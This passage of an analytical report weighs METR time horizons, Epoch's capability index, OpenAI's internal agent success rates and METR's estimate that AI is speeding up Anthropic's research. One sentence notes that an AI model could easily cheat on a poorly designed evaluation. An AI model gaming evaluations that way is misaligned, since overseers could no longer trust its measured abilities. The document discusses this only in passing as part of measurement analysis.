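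### Is a tenfold increase always the same size of step?

METR's curve is fitted on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is then as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating task difficulty to the logarithm of human completion time with a spline, a smooth curve that can follow bends in the data. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore not much harder for a model than a 3-minute one, and progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

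They tested whether the bend was real by repeatedly fitting the curve to part of the data and predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though some differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4.

The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the criticism affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest values. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

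Their method gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its conversion into human time is wrong.

The conversion matters most for forecasting where data are scarce. Tasks of a week to a month could be another flat region, in which case horizons would jump from a week to a month with only a small gain in ability. The region could also be unusually steep, for example because long projects demand skills that short ones don't. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line will continue, and a method that assumes it will can't detect a bend.

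Kwa had already said that a spline would be better in principle. METR kept the simpler curve because it was easier to understand, the suite had too few tasks to support a more complicated one, and METR's calculations involve about 300,000 separate fits. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian's improvement probably came from fitting one curve shared by all models, so that every model's results help determine its shape.

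### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are too artificial and METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

The timings are rough. METR leaves out failed attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. But its testers are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. Kwa thinks that top engineers would also be faster and that other reasonable ways of combining the timings could change horizons by more than 25%.

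An error like that affects a trend less than a single value. If every human time is 25% too long, every horizon is 25% too long, and the doubling time doesn't change. The date when models reach a horizon of one working month shifts by a third of a doubling time, or about five weeks at the November rate. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew somewhat with task length would barely change the long-run trend.

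Errors in estimated task lengths could change the recent trend, though. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that METR has few timings for the longest tasks, which are the ones that distinguish recent models. If experts consistently estimate these tasks at twice their real length, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 didn't happen.

Training aimed at similar tasks is a more serious problem, because its effect has probably grown over time. Developers did far more reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, which could make the trend on METR's tasks steeper than the trend in other work. Companies' records of their own research tasks suggest that this has happened. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard.

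Horizons also vary greatly by subject. When METR applied its method to other subjects, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 19 to 24 months to close at 3.6 months per doubling.

In reply to critics, Kwa defends the long-run rate of growth on software and research tasks but not the exact horizon of any model. He wrote that he had "really no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He is also wary of interpreting horizons of months or years. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people, so a 167-hour horizon wouldn't establish that an AI could replace an employee for a month. Witkin is right that the chart can't be used to determine whether an AI could do that, but it is still good evidence of rapid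 progress on the kind of work it measures.

### Using Epoch's index as a check

The ECI avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI fits the formula from the beginning of the report to all the available scores, estimating every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D and steepness α together.

The formula lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, while model B has been tested only on the hard one and scores 50%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, A's log-odds on the hard benchmark are −2 and B's are 0, so B is 2 units more capable. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark. With enough overlapping scores, Epoch AI can link old models to new ones even though no single benchmark suits both.

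The drawback of capability scores is that their units have no everyday meaning. Nobody knows what an extra ten points would allow a model to do, whereas task length is measured in hours of human work, which are at least easy to picture.

Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026 is that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A steady rise in points is comparable to a steady doubling of the time horizon, because both measures are based on log-odds. (Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which METR used to look for an acceleration at that company.)

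Dividing one trend by the other gives a rule of thumb for converting between them. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to about 4 points. METR's January doubling times give 3.4 points for models since 2024 and 5 points for models since 2023. A model that scores 10 points higher than another should therefore have a time horizon roughly four to eight times as long.

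The conversion is useful when a new model has an ECI score but no reliable time horizon. But it works only if the two measures keep moving together, and a developer that concentrates on long software tasks could raise one faster than the other. It also doesn't address the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are tidier than real work.

The index is more convincing as a check on sudden jumps. In May, some observers thought Mythos had broken away from the trend because METR's tasks could barely measure it, but Marcus pointed out that it was near its expected place on the ECI. A model that leaps ahead on a few long software tasks but stays near the trend on a broad set of benchmarks has probably either advanced more narrowly than the leap suggests or benefited from noise.

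## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Test scores have risen fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, but much valuable work, such as choosing the right person to hire, can't be checked this way. A forecast that extends a benchmark trend to jobs, or to research as a whole, assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to this other work.

### Why a gap might exist

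Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so models get far more practice at fixing a broken program than at deciding whether the program is worth writing. Practice seems to matter even among checkable tasks. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models to compare with. It thinks this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this setup.

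Real work also depends on things nobody writes down. A researcher might ask an agent to rerun last week's comparison on the new data. Her colleagues would know which of three comparisons she means, and that one batch of the new data is faulty. A benchmark has to put all of this in the instructions, because the people and models taking it have no other way to know. Witkin quotes other differences that METR has listed between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and they seldom punish mistakes.

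Part of the gap may come from METR's testers being new to each task, rather than from differences in ability. Someone who maintains a payroll program might fix a bug in 12 minutes, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the code might need two hours, mostly to read it. If an AI fixes the bug, METR would count that as a two-hour task, even though it would take the maintainer 12 minutes. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an estimate that this difference can reach tenfold.

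These explanations lead to different forecasts. If insiders are always ten times as fast as outsiders, AI performance on real work lags the benchmark by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at METR's November rate, but improves just as quickly. If the gap comes from missing context, it should narrow as companies let agents read more of their records and keep notes between tasks. If it comes from a missing training signal, it could grow until developers find a good way to grade the work.

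### An earlier dispute over puzzles

Models can also fail because of how a test works. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made them steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely with more. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that point, and they still failed when the researchers told them the method. Many readers took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

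The sudden collapse is weak evidence for that, because a model's success rate can fall sharply as the puzzle grows even if its reliability per move stays the same. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake would finish an 8-disc tower 77% of the time, a 10-disc tower 36% and a 12-disc tower 2%.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen, also pointed out that long solutions ran into the limit on how much text a model could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did very well when he asked them for a short program that would print the moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. But one of Apple's findings still holds. A model that could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi made only a handful in a river-crossing puzzle, which suggests that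 familiarity with the puzzle mattered a lot.

Results from newer models have made the broader claim hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. But puzzles and games are still checkable, so this success is only indirect evidence about work that needs judgment.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test such work directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes two judgment-heavy tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes both. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

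Designing evaluations and making philosophical arguments both lack an automatic checker like Lean's kernel, and much of the skill in each is recognising faults that such a checker would miss. An evaluation can run without errors and still be worthless because it measures something nobody needs to know, or because a model could easily cheat on it. A philosophical argument can be logically valid and still assume what it is supposed to prove.

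The models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A design can evidently meet that bar without being useful to METR's staff. The graders are demanding judges because they design evaluations professionally. The result would be more informative if they had scored designs by human outsiders in the same way.

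Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and adding more will be expensive because experts have to read every attempt. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmarks, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

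The results fit METR's findings from earlier in the year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete versions of this task that would take humans weeks. The work is long but easy to check, since a tester can give both programs the same input and compare the outputs. The same agents were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

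### What happens when staff hand over real work

A company can also record how often agents succeed at the tasks its employees give them. These tasks come with vague instructions, unfinished code and missing context, so they are much less artificial than benchmark tasks. OpenAI published such records for its research organisation in September and November.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped tasks by estimates of how long a human would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even this record over-represents work that is easy to check.

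The November report covers tasks that agents completed without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents got much better at tasks of both lengths but still failed at most of them. The number of successes depends heavily on human help. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

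Success also varied greatly by kind of work. The percentages below come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they overlap.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
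| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Communication ranks above programming, the opposite of what we would expect if checkability explained everything. Code for running models is fairly easy to test, but it has to fit into a large system that an agent may have little information about, so missing context is probably a big part of the problem. Communication tasks may be shorter. They may also look more successful than they are, because a mediocre summary of an experiment doesn't fail as visibly as code that crashes.

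OpenAI's researchers see weaknesses that the percentages don't always reflect. TechRadar reports that agents struggle to plan experiments and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Staff also told OpenAI that they were still better than the agents at choosing promising ideas, though one had no confidence that this advantage would last.

### Naam's comparison

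Naam argues that these records show how badly benchmark charts mislead. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

He then converts ECI scores into the 80% time horizons that the benchmarks would predict, counting every five points as a doubling. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times the real figure.

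This gap is large, but it amounts to a little over five doublings, so it would close in about a year and a half at METR's November rate. Naam replies that the gap is growing, because the 80% length at OpenAI rose so slowly from June to October.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who said that exponential trends on METR's tasks and similar measures imply very short timelines. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but people disagree about what the difference means.

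Differences in how fast the people being compared work could explain much of the gap. If an insider is ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gaps shrink to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or six to seven months of progress. But ten is the top of the estimated range, so Naam is right that pace alone can't explain the whole gap.

Faulty tasks also shorten the measured lengths. If 10% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a β of 0.7, that halves the 80% length but shortens the 50% length by only a fifth. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, so his 16 minutes is more generous to the agents than OpenAI's own number.

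Marcus has long complained that a 50% standard ignores reliability, and Naam's choice of 80% avoids that complaint. But the right standard depends on how long it takes to check the work. For example, suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent completes it 46% of the time. If she can review the result in 20 minutes and does the task herself when the agent fails, she saves about an hour on average. If the review takes 90 minutes, she loses seven minutes on average.

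She breaks even when the success rate equals the review time divided by the task time, which is 11% for the quick review and 50% for the slow one. An 80% standard is too strict for much of programming. It suits work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, or work in which a missed mistake has very serious consequences.

This helps explain why OpenAI's staff value agents that fail so often. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the company's latest model than a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. Researchers presumably like the tools they help to build, but they probably wouldn't have answered that way if the latest model were useful only for 16-minute jobs.

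### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's two rows of figures allow a rough check on this claim. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's curve through the two points:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

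The agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, barely grew, much as Naam found, but their 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as on METR's tasks. Both results come from the same four percentages. Success rose so much on the longer tasks that the curve became flatter, which puts the 80% point at much shorter tasks. Thomas Kwa had warned that METR's own 80% horizons can mislead in this way.

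Two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% lengths lie well outside the range of the data. Errors in the estimated human times would also flatten the curve, because some short tasks would be classed as long and some long tasks as short. The 50% row is therefore more reliable than the 80% row, but still not very reliable.

Another check uses OpenAI's own capability index, which combines public and internal benchmarks and has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 9.6 points over seven months. If a doubling equals four or five points, the index rose by the equivalent of 1.9 to 2.4 doublings, while the 50% length of real tasks doubled 1.4 times. On this estimate, performance on real work improved about 60% to 75% as fast as performance on the benchmarks. The gap is growing, but much more slowly than the 80% figures imply.

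**Changes in what staff delegate.** OpenAI warns that some of the rise in success may come from changes in the tasks people choose to delegate. The effect could be large. For example, if staff delegated only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents succeeded at 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, then increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

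The September report shows some sign of such a shift. Technical help and monitoring, which agents are unusually good at, made up notably more of their output in August than in January. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which should lower the success rate, so the net effect is unclear. Telling whether agents improved or requests got easier would require giving each new model the same set of real tasks.

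OpenAI tightened security during Naam's four-month window. On 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, it shut down the service its training runs depended on and restored it with many more restrictions. In August it also confined Astra to more secure environments. Agents may have failed more often because they had less access, which would make the slow growth from June to October weaker evidence about their ability.

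### How much later real work might follow

The lag depends enormously on which of these measures a forecaster extends. Here is when each would reach a full working month, 167 hours, if its recent pace continued:

| Measure | Recent length | Doubling time | Working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | About 40 hours | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
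| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The last date is too uncertain to use as a forecast, since it extends a weak estimate by more than nine doublings. The first two are more informative and suggest that progress on real research tasks could trail progress on METR's tasks by about two years, although a month of an insider's work is a bigger achievement than a month of an outsider's.

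Even the 2029 date applies only to tasks that someone has already chosen and whose outcome a classifier can judge. There is no comparable date for when AI could choose the tasks itself, because METR has only just begun to measure that kind of judgment and has no doubling time to extrapolate from.

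## AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the dates in the last two sections assume that progress will continue at its past pace, but AI itself may raise that pace. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems do a growing share of this work. If better models shorten the work of making the next ones, improvements will arrive sooner than those dates suggest.

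Suppose some ability is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast from now on, the ability is about 14 months away, and if each new model raises the pace again, it is closer still. But research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so the date depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### A race against diminishing returns

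Forecasters often describe this race with a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time total research doubles. Software quality here means how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation.

The simplest version of the model assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. To double software quality, the total research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Because the AI also works twice as fast, each doubling takes

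2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, and the AI finishes it in 0.89 of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Here is how the three cases develop if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
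|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 27 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that software quality in the model becomes infinite after 55 months. That can't happen, so the model must stop being accurate before then, but software could improve enormously first. Forecasters call this case a software-only singularity because it needs no extra chips.

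The model's assumption that software twice as good does twice as much research is optimistic. Ten copies of an AI system working side by side usually achieve less than one copy working ten times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Research also requires experiments, and better software doesn't add chips, although it can reduce the computing power some experiments need. If research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and only the thinking doubles, research output rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow.

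Humans still do much of the research, and each task that AI takes over from them adds to the total research effort. Progress can therefore speed up during the handover even if r is below 1. The value of r matters most once few tasks are left to hand over. This makes an acceleration in 2026 good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but weak evidence of how far the speedup will go.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

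The best outside evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

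According to the list that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training computation, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

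Much of this acceleration can't be seen from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given the acceleration as 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz says that the released models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models may also explain why Epoch AI's public index has risen at a fairly steady rate for two years.

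METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

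This is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR has shown some independence. In a companion review, it found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

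McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. The speed-up from AI is then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

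or about 1.7. (The match with the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is a coincidence, since that figure covers acceleration from all causes.) Treating the causes as multiplying each other instead of adding gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, so the method hardly matters.

The two inputs matter much more:

| Total acceleration | Speed-up if AI causes 50% | Speed-up if AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
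| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3, so the speed-up could be anywhere in this table. The periods also differ, because the 1.9 is an average since October 2025 and the 80% applies only to the acceleration now. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% figure is the weaker of the two because METR's main reasons for it are redacted. The public evidence does rule out one other explanation, since METR is confident that Anthropic did not get faster by scaling up training computation more quickly.

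The exact figure matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Her view is reasonable given an estimate of "around twice", but METR's measured figure is slightly below two and its interval extends well to either side.

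Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true value might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

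### Twice the progress takes much more than twice the labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers' own work by far more. Cotra works this out in steps.

Progress in effective compute comes from better software and from more training computation. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress when it originally supplied half of the growth, and two and a half times as fast when it supplied two thirds. Cotra puts the factor at two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

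Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computation for experiments).

If computation stays the same, multiplying output by two to three requires multiplying labour by four to nine. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra guesses that, after several months at this pace, Anthropic's researchers must be getting a boost of about ten times.

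A tenfold boost here means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring nine more people per researcher would help much less, because large teams spend time coordinating and much research has to happen in sequence.

These steps also magnify any error in the starting estimate. If software supplied half of the earlier growth and AI caused all the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for total acceleration would correspond to a labour boost of 2.6 to 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If AI's speed-up were 1.7 instead of 2, the boost would be about four to six times.

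### Anthropic's automation figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its staff use AI:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Level of the early 2020s | 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| Claude's success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of training code in a recurring test | About 3 times (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52 times (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
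| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's June figures, as Tom's Hardware reports them. The publication points out that no outsider has audited the figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. Anthropic also said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. The last row comes from a September post, for which Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work.

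These figures don't directly measure the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The training-code test covers a narrow, easily checked task, so making that code 52 times as fast doesn't imply an equal speedup in developing the next model.

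Still, an eightfold rise in code probably reflects some gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output in all the standard economic models he tried. For example, if coding and everything else matter equally in the formula above, writing eight times as much code while everything else stays the same would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about quality is questionable because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

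Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved on less important work.

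METR has also distrusted such surveys when they supported the opposite conclusion. In February, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

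That possibility now seems to describe events best. Interviewees told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance rather than from models working alone. They saw some signs that models' independent work would soon matter more.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much expectations have shifted. The post examined the claim by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its staff did everything four times as fast. It judged a gain of that kind very unlikely, but said in its title that timelines would be radically shorter if the claim were true.

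### Other explanations

Anthropic may be progressing faster because its rapid growth lets it pay for more researchers, better data and more experiments. But spending that grows at a constant rate would only sustain the old pace, so spending can explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster than before. METR has ruled this out for training computation, and it also looked at headcount. The public evidence does less to rule out faster growth in spending on data and experiments, which may account for some of the 20% that METR doesn't attribute to AI.

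Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which takes less effort than advancing the frontier. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it is.

The comparison with other companies supports this objection. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate. Its other explanation is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour either explanation, so a forecaster who wants a figure for the whole industry should give 1.4 considerable weight. If AI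 also caused 80% of this smaller acceleration, it would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

AECI is also limited because it mostly covers checkable tasks. AI probably helps most with research on these, since an agent can try many changes and keep whichever raises the score. Progress on work that needs judgment may not have doubled. This limits what we can conclude from the 1.9 figure, but it offers little reassurance about the loop itself, because much of AI research is checkable work, such as making training code faster.

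The speed-up could also be real but lead to little further acceleration. By Cotra's reasoning, if software supplied half of the earlier growth, doubling the pace of progress takes about nine times the labour. Doubling it again, to four times the old pace, would require software to improve at seven times its original rate. That would take 49 times the original labour, or 5.4 times as much as the first doubling, and more as ideas got harder to find. If the boost from AI stopped growing, progress would fall back towards its old pace as the easy ideas ran out.

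The boost seems to be growing quickly so far. If it doubled in a few months, as the staff polls suggest, a 5.4-fold increase would take about two and a half doublings at that rate, or roughly a year. But the polls are too weak to establish the rate, and a shortage of chips for experiments could stop extra labour from helping. The main reason to expect the loop to continue is that METR has not found a bottleneck, though it might not recognise one until AI makes labour plentiful enough to expose it.

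### How the AI Futures Model turns a speed-up into a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, maintains a computer model that simulates how automation changes the pace of AI progress. An important quantity in the model is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. If good taste lets a researcher learn as much from 10 experiments as a colleague learns from 30, it has the same effect as tripling the chips available for experiments. An AI with good taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

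Nobody knows the right values for taste or the model's other settings, so the forecasters give each one a range. They draw a value from every range, simulate the coming years, and repeat this many times. Each run gives a date for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast is the spread of those dates.

After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They kept the model and its ranges as they were, but discarded every run that did not match this figure in November 2026. Four invented runs show how the filter works:

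| Run | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2032 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.7 | Early 2027 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.7 | Late 2027 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2029 |

The November figure eliminates A and D. If the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, only C is left, and the date moves later because C's pace was rising more slowly than B's. The real model's median was February 2027 with the November condition alone, and it also moved later when Lifland and colleagues added the May condition.

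Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November at under 4%. One reason is that the speed-up seems to have grown so abruptly. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7, to three and a half times its earlier size. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point on the ECI has recently raised AI's usefulness in research by a larger factor than before. A forecast based on the earlier relationship would have given a much smaller speed-up for the same models.

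They considered changing the model's settings and structure, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The filtered forecast also deserves caution, because the model gave so little chance to what apparently happened. If the model's structure is right and the true values of its parameters are unusual, the filter works well. But if the structure is wrong, the surviving runs match METR's figure by luck and are a poor guide to what follows. The filter also treats 1.7 as a measurement, although it rests on METR's guess about AI's share. Filtering for a speed-up of 1.3 instead would keep a very different set of runs.

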